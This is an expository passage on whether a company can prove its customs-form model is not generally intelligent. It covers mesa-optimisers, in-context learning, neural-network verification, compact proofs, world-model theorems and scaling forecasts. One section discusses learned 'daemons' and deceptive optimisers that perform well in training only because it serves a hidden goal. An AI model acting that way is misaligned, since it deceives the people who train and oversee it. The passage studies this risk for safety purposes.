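None of these results rules out training that produces something capable, so the question remains what would make training do so. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A chess program that compares sequences of moves is an optimiser, but a table of good replies is not, however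 well it plays. Training also fits the definition, and if the network it finds is itself an optimiser, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimiser. The paper's main concern is that a mesa-optimiser's internal objective may differ from the one the engineers trained it on.

They expect mesa-optimisers mainly where tasks are varied. In their simple model, training can put *P* bits of "optimisation power" into a network that will face *N* kinds of situation. It spends *x* bits on a search procedure that helps in every situation, by an amount *f*(*x*), and divides the remainder among rules for particular situations. The benefit in each situation is

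$$\frac{P - x}{N} + f(x)$$

This is largest where the slope of *f* equals 1/*N*. If *f*(*x*) is the square root of *x*, the best choice is *x* = *N*²/4. That means 25 bits of search for ten kinds of situation and 2,500 for a hundred, as long as *P* is larger than that. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows how to measure *f* for a real network, but it is plausible that memorised rules become less worthwhile as the number of kinds of situation grows.

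The network also needs enough capacity to hold a search procedure, and training has to be able to reach that procedure through small improvements. A preference for simple networks makes search more likely, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules. A penalty on running time makes it less likely, because searching takes longer than looking up an answer.

Proving that a training pipeline never yields a mesa-optimiser would not prove that it never yields general intelligence, because optimisation and generality are separate properties. A chess program is an optimiser that can only play chess, and a generally intelligent network might rely on a huge stock of learned habits with no explicit objective inside it.

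### Networks that learn from their prompts

Researchers have found learning algorithms inside networks trained only to predict. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on prompts that each contained examples of a different hidden rule. Each rule multiplied each of 20 input numbers by its own random weight and added up the results. After each example, the model predicted the output for the next input. Its parameters stayed fixed while it read the prompt.

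The trained model predicted almost as accurately as least squares, the textbook method for fitting such rules, which needs 20 examples to determine the weights exactly. The model could not have done this just by recalling rules from training. It saw about 32 million of them, but 20-dimensional space is so large that even the closest one to a new rule would typically leave an error of about 0.2, on a scale where always guessing zero scores 1, and the model's error was far lower. Garg and colleagues also trained models on decision trees and small neural networks, and these models matched or beat standard learning algorithms.

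Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) proposed a mechanism in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which repeatedly changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the error fastest. Suppose the weights start at zero and the prompt contains *k* examples, with inputs *x*ᵢ and outputs *y*ᵢ. After one step of size η, the prediction for a new input *x* is

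$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x)$$

Each known output is weighted in proportion to how closely its input matches the new one. An attention layer without the softmax can compute this weighted sum exactly. Von Oswald and colleagues found parameters that do this, then trained one-layer models from scratch and found that their predictions nearly matched the weighted sum. Deeper models behaved like several steps of an improved version of gradient descent.

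Whether such a network counts as a mesa-optimiser depends on how loosely the term is used. The network improves a set of implicit weights, but a single step is one weighted sum, which is a search only in a loose sense. For the freight company, the label matters less than the finding that a network with fixed parameters can learn a rule its engineers never showed it.

Later work disputes how far the mechanism extends to large language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ordinary text, and found that the order of the examples affected it differently than it affects gradient descent. In *Learning Without Training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show more broadly that, under simplifying assumptions, reading a prompt has the same effect on a transformer block's output as a small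 change to the block's weights. This describes how a frozen network can adapt, but it does not show that the network learns well, because the equivalent change in weights may not be useful.

The training data also affect whether a learner appears. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of different rules in the training set. With few rules, the model treated each new prompt as if it came from one of the training rules. Above a certain number, it could learn rules that were not in the training set. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' argument about varied tasks and suggests that a narrow dataset offers some protection. However, the threshold in a small regression experiment can't be used to estimate the threshold for customs forms.

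### Would the smallest circuit be free of optimisers?

If a preference for simple networks encourages search, a different preference might prevent it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised this possibility in an informal 2018 post, where he asked whether minimal circuits are "daemon-free". He used "daemon" to mean a learned optimiser with its own goal, which performs well in training only because good performance serves that goal. A circuit has no loops, so choosing the smallest one, unlike choosing the shortest program, limits total computation and penalises wasteful reasoning.

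The argument that the smallest circuit contains no daemon runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the smallest circuit for some task does contain a daemon.
2. The daemon has to work out that doing the task serves its goal, and also how to do the task.
3. Only the working-out of how to do the task affects performance, so someone could remove the gates that reason about the goal.
4. The result would be a smaller circuit that does the task equally well, which contradicts the first step.

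Christiano suspected the conclusion was right but presented it as an open question. Step 3 is the weak point, because a circuit that plans how to reach its own goal could use the same gates to plan how to do the task, and then there might be no separate part to cut away.

Hubinger gave a counterargument in *Are Minimal Circuits Deceptive?* (2019). Some tasks are so varied that storing a good strategy for each case would take more gates than searching for one when the case arises. The smallest circuit for such a task has to run its own search. That search could turn up a deceptive optimiser for the same reasons that the engineers' search could, so preferring small circuits would only move the problem from the engineers' search to the circuit's. This depends on the inner search being prone to such results, which is plausible but has not been observed in a minimal circuit.

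Both arguments are about hidden goals, and the question of generality is simpler. Removing a daemon's goal would leave its ability to work out how to do things, which is the part that might be general. In the task Garg and colleagues set, the right answer depends on the examples, so every circuit that does the task well, including the smallest, has to infer the rule from them. So a preference for small circuits can remove a learner only where the task doesn't reward learning.

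The engineers also could not apply the preference exactly. Hirahara's paper, which supplies the hard problem in the Ingenia theorem, also proves that it is NP-hard to find the size of the smallest circuit that fits a partly filled table of inputs and outputs. Christiano's argument needs that smallest circuit. Like the other hardness results, this one does not rule out finding a fairly small circuit in an easy case, but a circuit with even a few spare gates might have room for the reasoning that step 3 removes.

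### From learning a rule to learning anything

A network that can fit any linear rule in 20 dimensions is still extremely narrow. Garg and colleagues trained a separate model for each family of rules, and none of the models could process language. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni trained transformers on several families at once. The models were good at identifying which family a prompt came from, but they did badly on functions outside the training families, including combinations of two families they handled well individually.

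Large language models learn a much wider range of tasks from their prompts because their training text contains a much wider range. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), de Wynter argues that this counts as learning in the mathematical sense. In de Wynter's large set of tests, however, it generalised only to a limited extent to unseen tasks, and accuracy varied a lot between tasks with similar formal structure. Those results describe particular models available by 2025 and do not limit what later models can do.

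The freight company's model would probably fall somewhere between these cases, and the engineers' choice of data could shift it towards one or the other. If tariffs never changed, a network could do well by memorising them. But if schedules change every month and each training example includes the one in force on that date, a network that can apply an unfamiliar schedule will score better than one that remembers old schedules, so training will favour it. That network would have learned to follow new written rules about goods and prices. No known theorem determines how much further the ability would extend, for instance to written rules on other subjects.

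## Proving and inspecting properties of a trained network

Once training ends, the freight company has a single network, so its engineers only need a claim about that network rather than every network the pipeline could have produced. If they cap its input at 1,000 tokens and its output at 500, it also becomes decidable whether the network meets a machine-graded definition of general intelligence, because a computer could in principle try every prompt.

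With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to try. Testing a random sample would not help much, because almost all random strings of tokens are gibberish, and even a very capable model would do nothing useful with them. A proof therefore has to cover enormous numbers of prompts at once by reasoning from the network's structure.

### Hard in the worst case

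The capped model can be written out in bits as a circuit. Computer scientists have looked for a version of Rice's theorem for circuits, in which "no fast algorithm exists" replaces "no algorithm exists". Changing only that phrase would make the theorem false, because some properties that depend only on a circuit's behaviour are easy to check. For example, running a circuit once shows whether it outputs 1 when all its inputs are 0.

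*A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* (Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 1999) builds on a narrower version of Rice's theorem that Borchert and Stephan proved for counting properties of circuits. A counting property depends only on how many of a circuit's possible inputs make it output 1. Unless every circuit has the property or none does, deciding whether a circuit has it is at least as hard as any problem in the class UP. In these problems, each "yes" case has exactly one certificate that a computer can check quickly, and a "no" case has none. Hemaspaandra and Rothe extend the result to problems whose "yes" cases can have several certificates, up to any fixed number. Researchers generally believe that some of these problems have no fast algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

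The engineers could formalize the claim the board wants by attaching an automatic grader to the model. The combined circuit would read a prompt and output 1 if the prompt gets the model over a pass mark. By this test, the model is not general if no prompt makes the circuit output 1. Deciding whether a circuit never outputs 1 is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary logical formula has no solution.

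*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar result for neural networks directly. The networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If an analyst knows which units output 0, they can treat the rest of the network as linear and quickly check a simple property with a standard method called simplex. But with *n* units there may be 2ⁿ combinations to consider, and Katz and colleagues report that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete.

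A tiny network shows why the cases matter. It reads one number *x* between −1 and 1, computes max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*) with two ReLU units, and outputs their sum. To prove that the output never exceeds 1, an analyst might start by bounding each unit separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, but this only proves that the sum is at most 2. Splitting the problem into cases proves the tighter bound. If *x* is at least 0, the output is *x*, and otherwise it is −*x*, so it never exceeds 1.

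These results, like the hardness results about training, concern the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to analyze. The Reluplex algorithm temporarily allows a ReLU unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, fixes these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits into cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues used it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units, so a naive analysis could have had to check 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases. They still proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as ones with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

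### What current tools can verify

Verification tools now compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams submitted tools for the latest round, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gains 10 points for correctly proving the property or finding a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The time limits for all the problems in one benchmark can total at most six hours.

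The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the two steps from the tiny example: it computes bounds for the whole network on a graphics card, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. It also supports transformers. The benchmarks still include the collision-avoidance networks, but others use far larger image classifiers, such as VGG-16, whose standard version has about 138 million parameters.

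That is impressive growth in nine years, but network size is only part of the difficulty. A typical property is robustness, for instance that no small change to the pixels of one photograph will change its label. Across such small changes, many units stay at 0 or stay positive, so the tool has fewer cases to check. The board's claim covers every prompt the model could receive, from customs forms to chess problems, and different prompts will switch different units. Proving that VGG-16 is stable around one photograph is therefore a much smaller task than proving something interesting about it for all photographs.

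A proof may also concern a slightly different network from the one the company runs. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues describe counterexamples so close to the boundary that whether they count can depend on the software version and the order of operations. In 2026 the organisers fixed a reference version so that results would be repeatable, but they acknowledge that this does not give an answer that holds across all implementations. For the customs model, a rounding error could change one token and then everything the model writes after it. A careful proof would have to cover the rounding on the company's own chips.

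### Nobody has the formula

Even with a verifier that could handle all 10^5,000 prompts, someone would still have to specify what to prove. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) considers only properties that an analyst can write as linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, such as "If the distance exceeds this value, the score for 'clear of conflict' is the highest." The competition's standard format originally could not express properties that involve running the same network several times, which is how a language model writes a sentence. A new version in 2026 addresses this and also allows nonlinear operations.

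Nobody has written a formula for "generally intelligent" that a verifier could use, so neither format has one. Chollet's definition is mathematical but uncomputable, and the other definitions in use depend on batteries of tests. The engineers could give the verifier a battery and a pass mark, but even that is harder to state than it looks.

Suppose researchers ask a verifier to prove that no 1,000-token prompt, placed before every question, gets the model above 50% on 600 four-option multiple-choice questions. The answers take 1,200 bits, and 1,000 tokens can carry about 16,600 bits, so a prompt could simply list the answers. A network that could only look up numbered answers would then score above 50%, so the verifier could not certify it, even though the system is obviously narrow.

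The engineers could exclude prompts that give the answers away, but they would need a formula for "gives the answers away", and a prompt can encode answers in countless ways. A better solution is to use a million questions with unrelated answers, because no prompt could then contain enough information for lookup alone to reach 50%. However, the claim to be verified, written out as a circuit, would then contain a copy of the network for every question, making the verification problem about 1,700 times bigger.

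Verification therefore faces two separate obstacles, the computation it requires and the difficulty of specifying what to verify. Faster verifiers would help with the first, but the board would still need to know which battery captures general intelligence. Some precise properties are easy to prove but reveal little about generality. For example, a few lines of code can guarantee that the system outputs only "flag" or "pass", but as the one-bit-at-a-time essay showed, that restriction does not make the system narrow.

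### The case for proof, and its limits

Supporters of formal methods in AI safety know that proofs take a lot of work, but doubt that anything weaker is good enough. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, Omohundro (2015) argues that a responsible developer needs a very convincing argument before deploying an advanced system, and that a rigorously correct argument is a mathematical proof. He points out that Intel began formally verifying its hardware after a division bug in its Pentium chip cost it $475 million. He proposes starting with highly constrained systems and proving simple properties, such as that a system runs only on specified hardware, stays within its allocated resources and does not replicate itself. Those systems would then help to build and verify more capable ones.

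Tegmark and Omohundro made a longer case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) divides a guarantee into three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both.

These programmes aim at safety, and most of the properties they try to prove would not rule out general intelligence. For example, a generally intelligent system could run on approved hardware and never copy itself. If the board is mainly concerned about what the model might do, proving such constraints could be a better use of money than proving that the model is narrow.

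Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, objects that people care about consequences, while a proof covers only actions. Even if a robot provably never issues a forbidden command, a permitted command can still cause an accident if the world does not behave as expected. Jilk concludes that trying to validate outcomes in the physical world is futile and that researchers should stop using the language of certainty about the safety of general AI. Jilk is right that a proof is only as reliable as its model of the world. But the conclusion goes too far if it means that proofs are worthless, because proving that a system never issues a dangerous command still removes one cause of accidents.

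The objection is weaker against a proof of non-generality. Whether a model solves a written puzzle depends only on its output, so the analyst doesn't need to model how people will react. But if the definition of general intelligence includes running a warehouse, the specification has to describe forklifts, staff and late deliveries, and Jilk's problem applies again.

Jilk also explains that proofs about learning systems are burdensome because developers have to repeat them whenever the system changes and allow for everything it might learn. He considers a less burdensome design, in which a separate filter checks each proposed action against a fixed set of rules. The developers would verify the filter once and could then retrain the agent without verifying the filter again. The freight company could use such a filter to restrict what the model does in the company's computer systems without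 determining what the model is capable of.

### Using a network's mechanism to shorten a proof

An analyst who knows how a network works can ignore most of the cases that a general-purpose verifier would consider. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on a deliberately simple problem. They trained 151 transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer with one attention mechanism. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

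Gross and colleagues then used mechanistic interpretability, the practice of working out from a network's parameters what algorithm it has learned. They found that the attention mechanism gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight for each increase of one in its value, so the largest number dominates the weighted average. The model then copies that number to its output.

A proof in their sense has two parts. One is a program that computes a figure from the network's parameters, and the other is a mathematical argument that, for any network of this kind, the figure never exceeds the true accuracy. They measure a proof's length mainly by the amount of computation that the program needs. They wrote 102 versions, which use different amounts of knowledge about the mechanism:

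| Strategy | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Analyse the separate paths through the model | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Use more of the learned mechanism | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for tightening the bound | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

Analysing the paths separately reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further saves much less computation and lowers the guarantee much more. Some of the shorter proofs are valid but guarantee an accuracy of only about 0.0003%, which is useless. Gross and colleagues find that shorter proofs seem to require more understanding of the network, and that more accurate understanding gives tighter bounds.

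"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies unexplained noise as a major obstacle to proving properties of a trained network. The network only approximates the simple algorithm that researchers use to explain it, and its parameters contain small deviations with no apparent structure. A proof has to assume that these deviations combine in the worst possible way. In a network with many parts, that worst case can be enormous even if the real effect is tiny.

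These proofs show that a model is good at something, but the board wants to know that its model is bad at most things. An analyst can use the same method for this, because the score can be any measure of performance, including the failure rate. However, a proof of incompetence has to assume that the unexplained parts of the network help performance as much as possible, whereas a proof of high accuracy assumes that they harm it as much as possible. If a tenth of a network with ten billion parameters remains unexplained, the proof of incompetence has to allow for whatever a billion parameters could do.

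The bounds also concern average performance over a fixed set of inputs, here all equally likely. A guarantee that a model is not general has to hold even for the prompt that elicits its best performance. An analyst could prove that the customs model fails on 99.9% of randomly chosen prompts without ruling out a prompt that turns it into a capable assistant. The experiment is good evidence that understanding can replace brute force, but only for a one-layer model whose algorithm can be described in a sentence.

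### Arguments that are weaker than proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, hopes to handle noise by accepting arguments weaker than proofs. Suppose 1,000 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.01. A proof has to allow for a total of 10, in case they all have the same sign, but if their signs are independent, the total will typically be about 0.3.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu call this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). People who reason this way assume that quantities are independent until someone points out a connection, and then revise their estimate. Unlike a proof, which remains valid whatever else anyone learns, a heuristic argument can turn out to be wrong because someone overlooked a connection.

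This would be of little use if networks could have surprising properties for no reason. ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture makes precise the hope that they cannot. It concerns reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. The circuits have 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits, and the surprising property is that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in *n* zeros, and in a random circuit each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that also does. With *n* at 20, about a million inputs should do so, so it would be very surprising for a random circuit to have none.

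ARC conjectures, but has not proved, that there is a fast checker that can recognise the reason. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short explanation would make the checker accept, but for 99% of random circuits no explanation would. Even if the conjecture is true, someone still has to find the explanation for a given circuit.

An explanation for a trained network's property may be harder to find if someone has hidden it. If an engineer designs a circuit to have a strange property, the design explains the property, but the engineer can keep the design secret. Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, some deliberately hidden functions are undetectable by any efficient analysis.

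If the freight company's customs model has a general intelligence, training built it by accident through a long series of small changes, most of which presumably improved the score. The engineers can record those changes, and an analyst could try to extend an explanation of the network after each one instead of starting with the finished network. This is some reason to expect an accidental ability to be easier to explain than one that someone deliberately hid. The explanation may still be too long to use, since training may also produce structure that is merely complicated.

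A heuristic argument for non-generality would estimate how well the network does on a wide range of tasks, given everything the analyst has found in it. For a network with random parameters, the estimate would be close to chance. For a trained network, the analyst cannot assume chance performance just because they have found no evidence against it, since training has selected the parameters for performance. The estimate is credible only if the same method also accounts for the abilities the model is known to have. If the method predicted that the customs model could not read customs forms, the board would have no reason to believe its prediction about chess.

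### World models in general agents

Another approach is to find something that every general agent must have and show that a particular network lacks it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a certain kind of general agent must have a world model, meaning approximately correct probabilities for what happens after each action.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and every state is reachable from every other. The probabilities of moving between states do not change over time, and the agent always sees the current state. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the door, then open it", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent counts as general up to depth *n*, with failure rate δ, if its chance of achieving every goal up to that depth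 is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance for that goal. The agent must also choose its actions without randomness.

Let *p* be the true probability that some action in some state leads to some next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate *p̂* from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

To see how the procedure works, imagine a warehouse robot and a sticky door that opens on 30% of attempts. An analyst who does not know this figure offers the robot a choice between two goals:

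1. Press the left button, then try the door 100 times and have it open at most *k* times.
2. Press the right button, then try the door 100 times and have it open more than *k* times.

When *k* is 0, the right button is the better choice. As the analyst raises *k*, the left button's chance of success increases, reaching about 46% at 29 and about 55% at 30. A perfect agent therefore switches buttons at 30, and the analyst concludes that the door opens about 30 times in 100. The robot never has to try the door, because the analyst only needs to know which button the robot would press first.

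An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so the error depends on δ. The goals in this example have a depth of 201. If δ is 0.1, the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.048, so the estimate must lie between roughly 25% and 35%. An agent that could manage only shorter sequences would give a less precise estimate.

The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for such immediate goals without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. For example, a robot that has to open the door now only needs to know which action is most likely to open it, not how likely that action is to work.

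They also tested a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the relationship still holds when the assumptions are violated to some extent, at least in a very small world.

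### Using the theorem in reverse

If every general agent yields an accurate world model, an agent that does not yield one is not general in this sense. If the procedure estimates that the door opens 60% of the time when it actually opens 30% of the time, the robot provably fails the definition at a depth of 201 and a failure rate of 0.1.

Failure to find something inside a network usually proves little, because the search may have been poor. With this procedure, failure is conclusive, because the procedure works on every agent that meets the definition. It also needs only about 100 questions to reach an answer for one door, while exhaustive testing of a language model would take 10^5,000 prompts.

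However, the analyst has to know the true probabilities. This is easy in a laboratory, but nobody has a table of probabilities for everything that can happen in a freight company. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) narrows the problem by certifying an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, but its certification algorithm still takes the true probability as an input.

The definition also excludes people. A new employee who guessed that the door opens 60% of the time would fail, even though they would know better after trying the handle for ten minutes. The agent has to choose a button before making any attempts, so the test measures what it already knows about one environment. General intelligence includes the ability to cope with unfamiliar environments, where even a very intelligent agent starts with wrong estimates.

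A greater depth makes this worse. Lu and colleagues consider non-optimal agents whose choices are deterministic and depend only on the goal and the current state. They prove that, for any fixed standard of this kind, every such agent will fall short at some depth. An analyst could therefore disqualify any of these agents by asking for long enough sequences. As with the long lists of crates, failure is informative only at lengths people can manage.

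Language models are also difficult to analyze this way because they have no built-in input for goals, so the analyst has to put the choice of buttons into words. If a model responds poorly because of the wording, it will seem to have no world model, even though it might give consistent answers to a better prompt or after some fine-tuning. A failed extraction therefore shows only that the model, used in that way, is not a general agent. Ordinary tests have the same limitation. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) identifies the related assumption that the agent receives an explicit task, and studies agents that have to infer the context from their own experience.

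Some other assumptions matter less. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of their environment, provided that δ is below one half. An agent therefore can't avoid revealing its knowledge just by randomising. For non-random agents in a fully visible environment, Cifuentes also needs only goals with two alternative sequences, a much smaller set. But when an agent sees only part of its environment, the goals refer to the true state of the world, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if speed mattered, because the proof relies on an agent that wanders at random until it reaches the right place.

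The converse of the theorem does not hold, so finding a world model in an agent does not show that the agent is general. A thermostat with a table of accurate probabilities attached would contain a world model but could still only control the heating. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) derives a related result for agents that are optimal for one reward function, which suggests that narrow agents can also carry information about their surroundings.

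For the customs model, the guarantee is easy to obtain but of little use. The model reads a form and outputs a verdict, so it pursues nothing beyond the next step, and its answers about doors and buttons would almost certainly be meaningless. The board could conclude that it is not a general agent in this sense. The board could conclude the same about a system that answered any single question brilliantly but could not choose between long plans, even though a scaffold that broke plans into single questions might turn that system into a general agent.

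The theorem may be more useful before training. Richens and colleagues point out that learning to achieve these goals requires the same information as learning how the environment works. If the training data contain no information about how often the warehouse door opens, no training method can reliably produce an agent that chooses the right button, however large the network or the amount of computation. A file of old customs declarations omits most of what happens in the world, so the theorem rules out many abilities in an agent trained only on that file. But it rules out only success without practice. An agent that could learn from experience would try the door a few dozen times and then choose correctly, and listing what is missing from the data cannot show that training will not produce such an agent.

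## Forecasting a training run from smaller ones

Checking a finished network comes too late for a board that wants assurance before paying for the training run. Engineers can forecast the result by training a series of small models with the same method, measuring how the results change with size, and extending the trend to the full run. This gives an estimate rather than a proof, but the estimate can be very accurate for one quantity, the loss, which measures how badly a network predicts the next token.

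### A formula for the loss

If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The overall loss is the average over all tokens, and lower is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes how this average falls as a power of the model's size and of the training time. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

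$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having only *N* parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only *D* tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read about 240 of the results off a published graph and found constants that fit them better. In their version, *E* is about 1.817, *A* is 482, α is 0.3478, *B* is about 2,085 and β is 0.3658.

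Hoffmann and colleagues tested their approach by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was about four times the size of the largest models used to fit the formula, so applying the formula to it is an extrapolation. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the three terms are 1.817, 0.081 and 0.075, which gives a predicted loss of about 1.97. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the tokens, would need about a hundred times the computation and has a predicted loss of 1.89. The typical probability it gives the correct next token would be about 15%, compared with about 14% for Chinchilla.

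Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants give 1.92 and 1.81 for the same two models. For the larger model, the two fits therefore differ by almost as much as the improvement that a hundredfold increase in computation is supposed to bring. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy mainly to fitting software that stopped too early. The same fault made the confidence intervals far too narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably did fewer than 500. A board that trusted those intervals would have badly overestimated the forecast's precision.

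The Chinchilla formula has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) counts the models' parameters in three ways and finds each time that the compute-optimal ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) still uses the formula. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws exist even for models with a few million parameters, if engineers tune the models rigorously and extrapolate carefully.

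### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. Shortly after training started, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The prediction was highly accurate. Before training finished, OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation to predict GPT-4's pass rates on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. It sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

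OpenAI could not estimate very low pass rates, so it used only problems that every small model solved at least once when given many attempts. It therefore predicted how much better GPT-4 would be at problems that small models could already solve occasionally. The board is more concerned about things that small models never do.

Extending a trend can also give the wrong answer. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, models judge whether a bet was worth taking when a good bet lost or a bad one won. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI also reports no advance forecast of GPT-4's exam results. These include a simulated bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10% and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in the bottom 10%.

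### Why the loss does not reveal the abilities

The loss averages over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a difficult multiplication. If the loss on those tokens fell from 5 to 0, the model would go from hopeless to perfect at multiplication, but its overall loss would fall by only 0.00005. The standard error of *E* in Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is 0.03, 600 times as large.

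*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement in which models' performance on tasks correlated very strongly with how well they predicted 9% of tokens, and hardly at all with how well they predicted the other 91%. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that models trained with the same amount of computation can perform differently if their data differ. For example, a network trained on customs forms could predict them almost perfectly and be unable to write a letter.

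### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models trained with less than about 2 × 10²² FLOP (single arithmetic operations) scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems, but scores rose sharply above that level.

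Another of their examples is the Word in Context test, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be responsible. PaLM, a later model with the same basic design and about eight times the training computation, beat chance, so GPT-3's failure did not show that the architecture was incapable of the task.

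Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the models. A 20-step task illustrates the argument. Suppose a model completes the task only if every step is right, and errors are independent. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, it succeeds with probability *p*²⁰. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in computation halves the error rate per step:

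| Relative computation | Steps right | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 90% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 98.75% | 78% |

Accuracy per step improves smoothly, but the ability to complete the task seems to appear suddenly. On a test of 100 such tasks, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the next one would score zero about a third of the time.

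Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic instead of requiring every digit to be right, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. When they kept the strict scoring but added more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match the target text exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first.

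The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for forecasts because, without independence, the average accuracy per step does not determine the success rate. If a model gets 90% of steps right on average, its success rate on the 20-step task could be zero, if every attempt contains exactly two errors, or 90%, if all the errors fall in a tenth of the attempts.

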